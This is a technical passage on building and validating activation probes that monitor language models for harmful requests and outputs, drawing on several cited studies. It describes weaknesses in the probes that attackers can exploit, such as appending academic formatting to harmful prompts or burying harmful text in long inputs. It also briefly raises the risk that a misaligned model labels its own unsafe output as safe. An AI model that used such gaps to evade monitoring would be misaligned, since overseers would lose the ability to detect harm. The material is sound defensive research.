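The labelled set needs both compliant and violating long documents. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. If all the long documents added to fix this were compliant, the probe could learn that long prompts are safe. Half the conversations in the Iris training set are longer than 18,600 tokens, and the longest has about 221,000.

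Length can predict the label even when the formats look balanced. In Devbunova's raw data, the median test question had 248 characters and the median user request had 113. Devbunova sorted the test questions into 30 length bands and sampled the same number of user requests from each band, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind.

### Why a harmful objective does not settle the label

The builder of the set writes each prompt to fit a label, so the label is known in advance. The objective alone is not enough to label a conversation, because the model may refuse a violating request or offer only harmless help. If every part of the conversation were labelled "harmful", the probe would learn to flag refusals.

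Alfano and colleagues label conversations in chunks. A language model reads the whole conversation and divides it so that each chunk contains one request, action or explanation. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads up to it, so an alert during the reasoning counts as correct.

A language model judge then answers a fixed graph of policy questions about each chunk, using the conversation up to that point. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. If the judge is unsure, it moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk receives a label only if every branch followed leads to the same verdict. Otherwise it stays unlabelled, and the probe uses it only as context during training.

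The three phishing questions illustrate the rule. For the prompt "Write an email asking members to confirm their card number at this link", the answers to the first two questions are yes, but the third is unclear because the prompt gives no sign of who is sending the email. One branch ends in "compliant" and the other in "violating", so the prompt stays unlabelled. For "Write something about our office party", it is unclear whether the user wants a message to other people, but the text would not ask readers for anything private in either case. Both branches end in "compliant", so the prompt gets that label.

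This procedure produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks for training, of which 233,735 (22%) are harmful. At least one harmful chunk appears in 46% of the conversations. In the test set, 70% of harmful chunks are the model's reasoning, actions or responses.

In the test conversations, the judge left only 89 of 28,977 request chunks and 10 of 88,313 chunks of model output unlabelled. This may be because the questions settle almost every case, but a judge can also reach the same wrong verdict along every branch. Alfano and colleagues found signs of such errors when they read chunks that the judge had labelled harmless but the probe had flagged. Where the conversation also contained harmful chunks, many of these appeared to be harmful too.

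The researchers did not correct these labels, and they used the same procedure to label the training and test sets. A probe that reproduced the judge's systematic mistakes would therefore score higher on the test set than one that avoided them. Fixing this would require a test sample labelled by people who know the policy.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* includes a small human check of its labels. The researchers kept a pair of prompts only if at least two of three language-model judges rated the original unambiguously harmful and the rewrite unambiguously benign. A person who labelled 30 prompts from the remaining pairs agreed with 29 of the labels. With so few prompts, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The filter also removes borderline cases, which makes the labels cleaner but means a probe trained on them learns little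 about where the boundary between harmful and benign lies.

### One label per chunk or one per conversation

Dividing every conversation into parts and judging each part takes much more work than labelling the whole conversation once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a single label for each exchange between a user and Anthropic's Claude models, which records whether the exchange contains harmful content that calls for refusal. A probe trained this way has to learn which tokens determine the label.

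Alfano and colleagues compared the two approaches using probes with the same design, trained on the same conversations. They measured performance with AUROC restricted to thresholds with a false-positive rate of up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 still means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. The ranges cover three training runs with different learning rates.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful model output | Finding conversations that contain harm |
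|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

Probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better than those trained on chunk labels at detecting conversations that contained harm, but much worse at locating the harm. Conversation labels may therefore be enough for an operator who reviews suspicious accounts afterwards, but an operator who wants to stop a harmful response while letting a refusal through needs chunk labels.

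However, Alfano and colleagues derived the conversation labels from the chunk labels, marking a conversation as harmful if any of its chunks was. The experiment therefore does not show that labels based on a single reading of each conversation would work as well. A judge that read a long conversation only once might miss a single harmful step that judging chunk by chunk would catch.

### Auditing the set

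Before training, the builder can count how often each format, source, subject and length range occurs with each label. In the specimen set, every format should be half violating and half compliant. The builder should correct other large imbalances by adding examples or adjusting the sampling.

Counting reveals only the cues that someone thought to count, and several weak cues can together predict the label. A stronger check is to train a classifier that has no access to the language model. Kale and Vishwanath trained one on just seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on the usual test data for prompt injection, nearly as good as the probes, but fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when it had to tell attacks from their matched clean versions. A lexical baseline applies the same check to vocabulary, and the wording of some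 published benchmarks is enough to predict the label.

Nguyen and colleagues found that prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584 on their test data, while their best-generalising probe reached 0.816. Length is therefore not the main explanation for the probe's score, but cues that are harder to measure could be.

Somebody also has to read a sample of the prompts, especially if a language model wrote them. Devbunova found that the model that turned users' requests into multiple-choice questions sometimes filled in the answers. This made the rewrites look less like real test questions, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94% or 95% of them as tests. The stray answers had partly hidden the probe's reliance on format, so an artefact in the data can make a faulty probe look better than it is.

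### Keeping related prompts together

The last step is to divide the set into training data, validation data for choosing settings and thresholds, and test data. Dividing individual prompts at random would spread each scenario in the specimen set across all three. The probe might then be trained on a bare request for the chess club's fake email and tested on a role-play version of the same request. It could classify the test prompt correctly by recognising the chess club scam, so the result would be weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

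All six prompts from a scenario should therefore go into the same set, either training or test. If 160 scenarios go to training and 40 to testing, the test set contains 240 prompts but only 40 independent situations, so the statistical uncertainty should be based on 40.

Training and test sets can also overlap in less obvious ways. In Kale and Vishwanath's data, a clean twin depends only on the user's task, so attacks with different goals can have the same twin. They therefore removed test attacks whose twin had already appeared in training. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations on the same side of the split and resampled them as groups when estimating uncertainty. The 2,145 red-teaming conversations in their test set form only 290 groups, about seven conversations per group.

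### How many examples a probe needs

A probe for a simple property can work well with only a handful of positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positives but many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

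With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty among the five best kinds of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. With only five real violations, it is therefore better to keep the extra compliant examples than to discard them to balance the classes. But the advantage did not clearly carry over to new data. On spam text messages, probes trained on a few spam emails and many negatives had a slightly higher AUROC but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

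Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance got worse with ten or twenty times as many, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Some of the generated emails were also near-copies of one another.

Results for policy violations would probably be worse than these. Spam is an easy concept for modern language models, and the researchers kept only examples on which the model itself knew the right answer. A cyber policy with dozens of questions involves many more distinctions, and five examples cannot illustrate them all.

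The Iris probe kept improving as Alfano and colleagues increased its training data from 10 labelled chunks to the full 1,041,072, with no clear plateau. At 10,000 chunks, a probe that scores each token separately did about as well as the Iris design, which carries a memory from one token to the next. With more data, the Iris design was better at locating harmful chunks. The evidence is thinner above 10,000 chunks, because Alfano and colleagues trained only one probe of each design per size. Performance improves fairly steadily with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each further gain takes several times as much data as the last.

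The variety of the training data can matter more than its volume. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on about 325,000 chunks from red teaming alone and another on about 316,000 chunks from red teaming, deployment and vendors. On deployment and vendor conversations, the probe trained on the mixed set scored 0.836, compared with 0.698 for the other probe, using the same restricted AUROC as before. On red-teaming conversations, it scored slightly lower, at 0.930 compared with 0.937.

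Differences within the red-teaming data had much less effect. Probes trained on simulated computing environments scored 0.892 on conversations from real ones, compared with 0.903 for probes trained on real environments. Probes trained on another model's conversations, replayed through Beam, scored 0.897 on Beam's own conversations, compared with 0.926 for probes trained on Beam's. A builder with a limited budget can save money by simulating the environment, but should spend some of the budget on conversations from the system the probe will monitor.

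## From hidden states to a fitted classifier

Before fitting a classifier, a probe's builder has to choose which of a prompt's many hidden states to use. The choice affects which violations the probe catches.

### Which token and which layer

A chat model receives the user's words inside a chat template, a fixed text format with markers that show who is speaking. In Llama 3.1, five template tokens follow the user's last word: one that ends the user's turn, three that identify the assistant as the next speaker, and one for a blank line.

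These template tokens are the same for every prompt, so they are convenient places to read a hidden state. In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues studied, part of the hidden state depended only on the latest token. If large models behave similarly, this part adds the same amount to every prompt's score at a given template token, so it cannot make one prompt score higher than another. The training prompts need the same template as the prompts the probe will monitor, since a different template would change the hidden states.

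The choice among the template tokens has a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and injected instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly in datasets not used to train the probe. Fomin numbers the model's 32 layers from 0 to 31.

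| Test dataset | Layer 31, end of user's turn | Layer 31, end of template | Layer 25, end of user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 43 | 65 | 45 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 91 | 98 | 89 |
| LLMail (instructions injected into emails) | 71 | 29 | 72 |
| BIPIA (instructions injected into emails, code and tables) | 63 | 63 | 14 |
| InjecAgent (instructions injected into tool results) | 99 | 95 | 100 |
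| All 17 datasets, weighted by size | 82 | 79 | 74 |

Probing four tokens later raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. The earlier position did better when all 17 datasets were pooled, but LLMail is one of the largest. If every dataset counts equally, the two positions tie at about 81%.

This may be because, as Zhao and colleagues found, harmfulness shows mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal mainly at the end of the template. Models often refuse plainly harmful requests, so a signal of refusal would help on HarmBench and AdvBench, but it would help less with an injected instruction that the model does not recognise as an attack. Fomin did not test this explanation.

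There is no agreed best layer either. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews on a version of GPT-4o. A layer about three-quarters of the way through the model worked best. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) generally got the best results from middle layers for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

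A builder can avoid choosing a single layer by joining the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and found that using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the joined vector would have 131,072 numbers per token instead of 4,096, so the probe would have many more weights to fit.

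### Combining the tokens

A probe that uses only the last token depends on the model having carried the relevant information there. The alternative is to score every token and combine the scores, which is called pooling. Write hⱼ for the hidden state of token j and sⱼ = w·hⱼ for its score. The simplest pooled score for a prompt of n tokens is the mean:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Averaging the hidden states and then taking the dot product with w gives the same result as taking the dot product at each token and then averaging. But the mean dilutes short passages. If a 100-token request for an attack is hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, it contributes one part in 9,000 to the average.

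Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but a single misleading token can then cause a false alarm. A moving average is a compromise. Starting from e₀ = 0, it computes

eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁

and the probe reports the highest e. With α = 0.5 and all other scores at 0, a single token scoring 4 raises the average to 2, while three such tokens in a row raise it to 3.5. Sustained evidence therefore counts for more than an isolated spike.

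Kramár and colleagues compared these rules using linear probes trained with mean pooling on short prompts. On very long prompts, mean pooling missed 99% of attacks, while the moving average missed 2%. But the moving average also produced more false positives, because a rule that is sensitive to short harmful passages is also sensitive to harmless ones that resemble them. It flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for mean pooling, and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8%.

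Pooling the hidden states instead of the scores can work badly. Tillman and Mossing took the highest value of each dimension across all tokens and found that ordinary probes performed worse. The resulting vector can take its first value from one token and its second from another, so it may not resemble any hidden state the model computed. Averaging the hidden states after scaling them to equal length also did substantially worse than using the last token.

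### Rescaling and sparse features

The numbers in a hidden state can differ greatly in size. Standardisation puts them on a common scale by replacing each number x with (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the training prompts. Standardisation matters when the fitting procedure penalises large weights, because a number that varies little needs a large weight to affect the score. The builder should compute m and s from the training prompts alone and reuse them on the test prompts, so that no information leaks from the test set.

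Alfano and colleagues instead rescale each hidden state on its own, dividing its 5,120 numbers by the square root of their mean square. Two states that point in the same direction but differ in length then become identical. The language model applies the same normalisation inside its layers.

A more drastic change is to replace the hidden state with the features of a sparse autoencoder, computed as

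z = f(Ah + c).

A is a large matrix, c is a vector of offsets and f sets most of the results to zero. The autoencoder that Fomin used for Llama turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which 47 are active on average. Researchers can look up the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so a probe built on features is easier to inspect than one built on raw hidden states.

This readability usually comes with lower accuracy. Fomin's Llama probes reached an AUROC of 0.838 with sparse features and 0.912 with raw hidden states on datasets not used in training. The sparse probe used layer 27 and the raw probe used layer 31, but this does not explain the gap. A raw probe at layer 27 classified 82.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 74.5% for the sparse probe. Fomin also cites a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) across 113 tasks, in which sparse features did worse in 98%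 of settings.

There are exceptions where sparse probes do better. On Gemma-3-27B, Fomin's sparse probe classified 76.2% of prompts correctly and the raw probe 68.3%. Tillman and Mossing also found that sparse features beat raw ones in most of their tests on GPT-4o when they took each feature's highest value across all tokens. This pooling helps sparse features because each one is meant to represent a single concept, so its highest value shows whether that concept appeared anywhere in the text.

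But the advantage was less reliable on new kinds of text. When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, the sparse probes generalised worse than ordinary last-token probes. Sparse features are worth trying, especially for finding out what a probe has learned, but raw hidden states are the safer default.

### Asking a question before reading the state

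The methods so far reuse hidden states that the model computes anyway. Prompted probing instead runs the model on the conversation again with a question attached. Tillman and Mossing copy the conversation as plain text into a new user message and add a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". They read the hidden state at the last token, just before the model would answer, and fit an ordinary linear probe to it. For a fraud policy, the question could be whether the passage asks for a message that misrepresents its sender.

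The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at the last token. Prompted probes outperformed ordinary last-token probes, especially when there were few labelled examples. They also transferred well from English to other languages. The methods differed less when Tillman and Mossing trained the probes on single messages and tested them on multi-turn conversations.

A simpler alternative is to skip the probe and measure how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No". Tillman and Mossing found this a strong baseline that needs no training data, but every kind of probe could beat it with enough labelled examples. Combining the prompted probe's score with the model's own answer in one classifier did not substantially outperform the better of the two. Including up to 32 solved examples with the question did not help either, and for harassment and violence it tended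 to make the answers worse. Tillman and Mossing did not let the model reason before answering, though doing so might have improved the baseline.

The drawback is that the model has to process the whole conversation again. An operator with ten policies can reduce the computation by putting the questions after the conversation, so that the model processes the conversation once, followed by ten short questions. If each question came first, the model would have to process the conversation ten times. Putting the question both before and after gave only slightly better results.

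Prompted probing also changes what the score means. In the second run, the model judges a text, so the hidden state reflects how it classifies the conversation rather than what it represented while answering the user. Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitoring question, which an ordinary probe does not use, might prompt a misaligned model to label its own unsafe output as safe.

### Difference of means

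Once the builder has one vector per prompt, the simplest classifier to fit is the difference-of-means probe, whose direction is

w = μᵥ − μ꜀,

where μᵥ is the average vector of the violating prompts and μ꜀ that of the compliant ones. A natural threshold is the score of the point midway between the averages, w·(μᵥ + μ꜀)/2. Nothing needs tuning, and the calculation takes one pass through the data.

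A small invented example shows how this method can fail. Suppose each hidden state has only two features. Feature 1 tracks the task and is high for phishing, while Feature 2 tracks the format and is high for role-play. All the violating training prompts are role-plays, and all the compliant ones are bare requests.

| Training prompt | Feature 1 (task) | Feature 2 (format) |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, role-play | 1.0 | 2.0 |
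| Violating, role-play | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Compliant, bare request | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Compliant, bare request | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The violating average is (1.1, 2.1) and the compliant average is (0.1, −0.1), so w = (1.0, 2.2). The midpoint is (0.6, 1.0), which gives a threshold of 1.0 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 1.0 = 2.8. The probe classifies all four training prompts correctly, although it weights format more than twice as heavily as the task.

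The probe misclassifies two new prompts. It misses a phishing request without role-play, at (1.1, −0.1), because the request scores only 1.1 − 0.22 = 0.88. It also flags a harmless role-play at (0.1, 2.1), which scores 0.1 + 4.62 = 4.72.

Adding two copies of each new prompt to the training set gives it a crossed design. The violating average becomes (1.1, 1.0) and the compliant average (0.1, 1.0). Subtracting the compliant average from the violating one cancels the format values, leaving w = (1.0, 0) and a threshold of 0.6. The probe now scores the phishing request 1.1 and the harmless role-play 0.1, so it classifies both correctly.

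With only one copy of each, the direction would be about (1.0, 0.73) and the threshold 1.33. The phishing request would score 1.03 and the harmless role-play 1.63, so the probe would still misclassify both, even though both were in its training set. A difference of means needs balanced formats, and a few counterexamples only reduce the error.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a similar case with real classifiers in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. In their synthetic training data, a feature for academic formatting correlated with harmlessness. They used this to attack their classifiers by adding requests for an abstract, keywords or journal references to harmful prompts. The attack worked on both classifiers that used sparse features and classifiers that used raw hidden states.

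Class averages also don't capture how widely the prompts in each class spread out. Fomin tested a related method that measures the distance from a new prompt to each average and adjusts for the spread in each direction. It classified 76.0% of prompts from unseen datasets correctly, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. Most of the loss came from instructions injected into other text, such as those in LLMail, where accuracy fell from 71% to 34%. But the method raised fewer false alarms, classifying 93% of ordinary emails correctly instead of 83%.

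### Regularised logistic regression

Logistic regression fits the basic probe by minimising the cross-entropy loss, usually with an added penalty on large weights. Wang and colleagues minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖².

The first part is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over N training prompts with labels yᵢ and estimated probabilities pᵢ. In the second part, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

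The penalty is necessary because hidden states have so many dimensions. With 4,096 numbers per state, a linear probe can in general separate any two groups of up to 4,097 prompts in total perfectly, even if the labels are random. Once the probe separates the groups, scaling up w and b pushes every training prompt's probability closer to 0 or 1, so the unpenalised loss can always fall further. The penalty stops this growth and favours directions that separate the classes without large weights.

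Logistic regression does not solve the problem in the two-feature example. As the penalty gets weaker, its direction on the original four prompts approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, which is proportional to (0.8, 2.0). This direction relies on format slightly more than the difference of means does and makes the same two errors.

The methods give different results once counterexamples are added. With one copy of each new prompt, feature 1 alone can separate all six prompts. A logistic regression with a weak enough penalty will find a direction that classifies them all correctly, while the difference of means still gets two wrong. Logistic regression can therefore make better use of a few counterexamples, as long as the penalty isn't too strong.

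The right penalty strength depends on the features. Tillman and Mossing found that raw hidden states needed a penalty about 100 times stronger than sparse features did. If one class is much larger than the other, the builder can also weight each example's loss so that both classes contribute equally to the total loss, as Fomin did.

Another version of the penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Wang and colleagues used it to select 0.01% of the numbers from all of a model's layers, about ten in total. A probe refitted on those alone still recognised grammatical sentences well. Randomly chosen sets of the same size also carried some of the signal, though less. Finding a few informative numbers therefore does not show that the model stores the property only there.

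### Small neural networks

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so it cannot represent every rule. Suppose one feature shows whether a message claims to come from a bank, and another shows whether the user works for that bank. The message misrepresents its sender when exactly one of these is true. A linear probe using these two features cannot separate those two cases from the two honest ones.

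A small neural network can. With one hidden layer, it computes

p = sigmoid(a·ReLU(Bh + c) + b).

B is a matrix of weights, a and c are vectors of adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of B acts as a separate linear detector, and the vector a combines their outputs. In the bank example, one detector could respond to a bank message from an outsider and another to a bank employee posing as somebody else.

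This flexibility also gives the probe more ways to fit accidents of the training data. Fomin's network had 512 hidden units, or about two million weights for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression. A linear probe may therefore be better when the training data comes from only a few sources. Kramár and colleagues trained on several kinds of prompt, and their strongest probes apply a small network to each token before pooling.

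### Learned pooling and memory

The mean treats all tokens equally, but an attention probe learns which ones matter. For each token, it computes a value v·hⱼ, which measures evidence of a violation, and a relevance q·hⱼ, which determines how much that evidence counts. Both v and q are learned vectors. The pooled score is

Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ).

Suppose three tokens each have a value of −1 and a relevance of 0, and a fourth has a value of 3 and a relevance of 2. The mean value is 0. Before division, the fourth token has a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the fourth token dominates the attention score, which is (7.4 × 3 − 3)/10.4, or about 1.8.

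But with 1,000 ordinary tokens instead of three, the score falls to about −0.97, so attention delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. This is consistent with a result from Kramár and colleagues, whose attention probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks in very long ones.

One of their remedies takes the highest value for each set of learned weights instead of a weighted average. Another computes the attention average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest window, so the rest of the document cannot dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token is averaged with its neighbours. Training on long prompts also fixed most of the problem, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

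A recurrent probe processes the tokens in order and carries a memory from one to the next. Alfano and colleagues use a compact design called a minGRU. In its standard form, each number in the memory follows

mₜ = (1 − gₜ)mₜ₋₁ + gₜuₜ.

The probe uses the current token to compute both the proposed new value uₜ and the gate gₜ, which lies between 0 and 1. The moving average described earlier has the same form, but its gate is fixed at 0.5. A learned gate lets the probe keep its memory through irrelevant text and replace it when something important changes.

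Suppose the memory is 3 after a harmful request. If the next token is uninformative, with a gate of 0.05 and a proposed value of 0, the memory falls only slightly, to 2.85. If the model then begins to refuse, and a token has a gate of 0.9 and a proposed value of −2, the memory drops to about −1.5. This example simplifies the memory to a single number. The Iris probe first reduces each hidden state to 64 features and then keeps a memory of 128 numbers. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters in total.

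Alfano and colleagues trained several probe designs on the same labelled chunks. For locating harmful chunks, the recurrent probe scored 0.884 on their AUROC restricted to low false-positive rates, a small network that scored tokens separately got 0.835, and attention pooling got 0.786. For deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, the three were much closer, at 0.950, 0.939 and 0.930 respectively.

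Attention pooling may have performed poorly because a highly relevant token from an early request keeps its large weight in the average, even when the model later refuses. Memory is therefore more useful for following changes during a conversation than for classifying a single short prompt.

### Learning from one label for many tokens

A probe trained on every token can receive conflicting labels for the same text if each prompt has only one label. Consider two prompts that both begin "Write an email to all staff about their passwords". One continues by asking for a warning against scams, and the other asks for a link that steals the passwords. If every token takes its prompt's label, the shared opening is labelled compliant in one case and violating in the other. The probe's best prediction for the opening is then a 0.5 probability of violation, even though nothing in it is forbidden.

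Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in the loss. Let zₜ be the score at token t before the sigmoid, and let T be the number of tokens. The loss for one labelled example is

L = Σₜ ωₜ ℓ(zₜ, y), where ωₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ).

The sums run over all T tokens. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy for one token, given its score and the label y. The weights ωₜ add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how unequal they are. A very high temperature weights all tokens equally, and one close to zero counts only the highest-scoring token.

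If a prompt's three tokens have scores of −2, −2 and 3, and the temperature is 1, the third token receives almost 99% of the weight.

| Label of the prompt | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Compliant | 1.10 | 3.01 |

If the prompt is violating, one high score is enough, and the low scores on the first two tokens add almost nothing to the loss. If the prompt is compliant, the single high score produces a large loss, just as a single false alarm in use could interrupt an innocent conversation. Training with this rule therefore pushes the probe to score at least one token high in violating prompts and to avoid high scores in compliant ones.

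A single token can still score high by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens before computing the loss. Each change helped on its own, and the fewest attacks got through with both. After training, they replace the 16-token average with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

Alfano and colleagues apply the weighted loss to each labelled chunk rather than to the whole conversation. This makes learning easier because the evidence must lie within the chunk. They also treat the weights ωₜ as constants when computing the gradient, so each update focuses on improving the scores of the tokens that currently have the most weight and ignores how changing a score would change its weight.

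### Choosing settings on separate data

The builder must now choose settings such as the layer, the token position, the penalty and the kind of classifier. Neither the training data nor the test data is suitable for making these choices. A more flexible probe will usually fit the training data better whether or not it has learned the policy, and if somebody tries 100 versions and reports the best test score, part of that score is luck.

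The builder therefore compares the versions on the validation data and uses the test data only once, at the end. Alfano and colleagues searched 108 settings for each of six probe designs, covering three layers and different learning rates, smoothing windows and loss temperatures. They ranked the settings by recall at a false-positive rate of 5%, averaging the results for chunks and whole conversations. The chosen layer differed between designs, so the best layer depends on the classifier as well as the data.

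Random starting weights also affect a probe's error. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. This reduced the weighted test error by 0.003 for the median design, compared with a typical run. The simplest and best designs differed by 0.039, so improving the design reduced error far more than repeating the training.

For some models, Fomin chose the layer and position based on accuracy on the held-out datasets, then reported results on those same datasets. This makes the results optimistic, though probably only slightly, because there were few options to choose from.

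The threshold is the last setting, and it depends on how costly each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data:

Σᵢ cᵢEᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ.

Eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight cᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.12)/55, or 0.015. A lower threshold that flags 1.5% and misses 5% has a weighted error of 0.018, so the first threshold is better by this measure even though it misses more than twice as many attacks.

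An operator can instead fix the false-positive rate and accept whatever recall results. The rate has to be measured on the unit the operator acts on. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and a conversation has 20 chunks, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations, assuming the errors are independent. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. They use separate thresholds for user requests and model output, because harmless requests and harmless output tend to receive different scores. On the test conversations, the false-positive rate was 5.4%.

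A very low target false-positive rate requires many compliant validation prompts. With 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single prompt, so one unusual example can move the threshold a long way. Adding violating prompts does not help, because they do not affect the false-positive rate.

The validation prompts should also resemble the prompts the probe will classify in use. Kramár and colleagues drew their validation and test data from different kinds of prompt, so that the test would show whether the threshold still worked when the kind of prompt changed. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across unseen datasets. For all the datasets together it was 0.01, far below the default of 0.5. An operator could not have known these values in advance, because finding them required the labels of the unseen prompts.

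## Tests for reliance on wording and format

A probe can score almost perfectly on held-out prompts and still rely on surface cues, because held-out prompts usually contain the same cues as the training prompts. To detect this, researchers change either the cue or the task while keeping the other the same, and check whether the probe's output changes. The lexical baseline instead changes the classifier's input, and the control task changes its labels, without changing the prompts.

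| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Result that points to a surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | Prompts and labels | The classifier sees only the text | It does about as well as the probe |
| Control task | Hidden states and type of probe | Random labels replace the real ones | The probe learns them nearly as well |
| Harmless rewrite | Grammar and format | Harmful content becomes harmless | The probe still flags the prompt |
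| Paraphrase | Meaning | Phrasing | The verdict changes |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | Vocabulary | Meaning | The probe flags the prompt |
| Typos | Meaning | A few characters | The verdict changes |
| Crossed formats | Task | Format | The score follows the format |

### High accuracy on familiar data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied several of these tests to probes for harmful requests. Like earlier detection studies, they used the last layer's hidden state at the last token. They fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary prompts, with at most 500 from each.

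Accuracy exceeded 98% on a held-out fifth of the same data for every combination of model and datasets. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful questions, and tested them on three other datasets. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same datasets | Dolly (ordinary) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
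|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

As used here, HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. The 70-billion-parameter model's second probe missed more than 99% of these prompts and did no better using other layers. On AdvBench, the 8-billion-parameter model's first probe detected 42% of the prompts using the last layer, 32% using the middle layer and 23% using the first.

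However, these figures depend on a fixed threshold, which can fail on new data even when the probe still ranks prompts well. Tsatsos's probes still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, where their old thresholds missed most of the toxic prompts. The collapse that Wang and colleagues found is therefore a reason to suspect surface cues, but it doesn't identify them.

### Classifiers that see only the text

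Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes as a lexical baseline. This simple method learns how much more often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful prompts than in ordinary ones. On the original datasets it classified 84% to 100% of prompts correctly, and usually more than 95%. Words and short phrases are therefore usually enough to predict the label, so a probe could achieve high accuracy on these datasets by detecting certain words rather than harmful requests. This doesn't prove that the probe uses those words, since two classifiers can assign the same labels in different ways.

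The baseline is more informative on prompts where the label can't be guessed from the words. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat classifiers that used only the text on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. He held out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart, so a classifier could not learn which label went with "kill". Prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.51 there, and single words gave 0.68. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead over the best text classifier shrank from 0.18 on XSTest to 0.03 on OR-Bench, while for the largest model it stayed at 0.20.

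How far probes outperform text classifiers also depends on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment from hidden states and 0.83 from words and word pairs. The text scores lower because phrases such as "not bad" mean the opposite of what their words suggest. The gap is smaller for sycophantic answers. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier reached 0.84 to 0.97, which was 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes.

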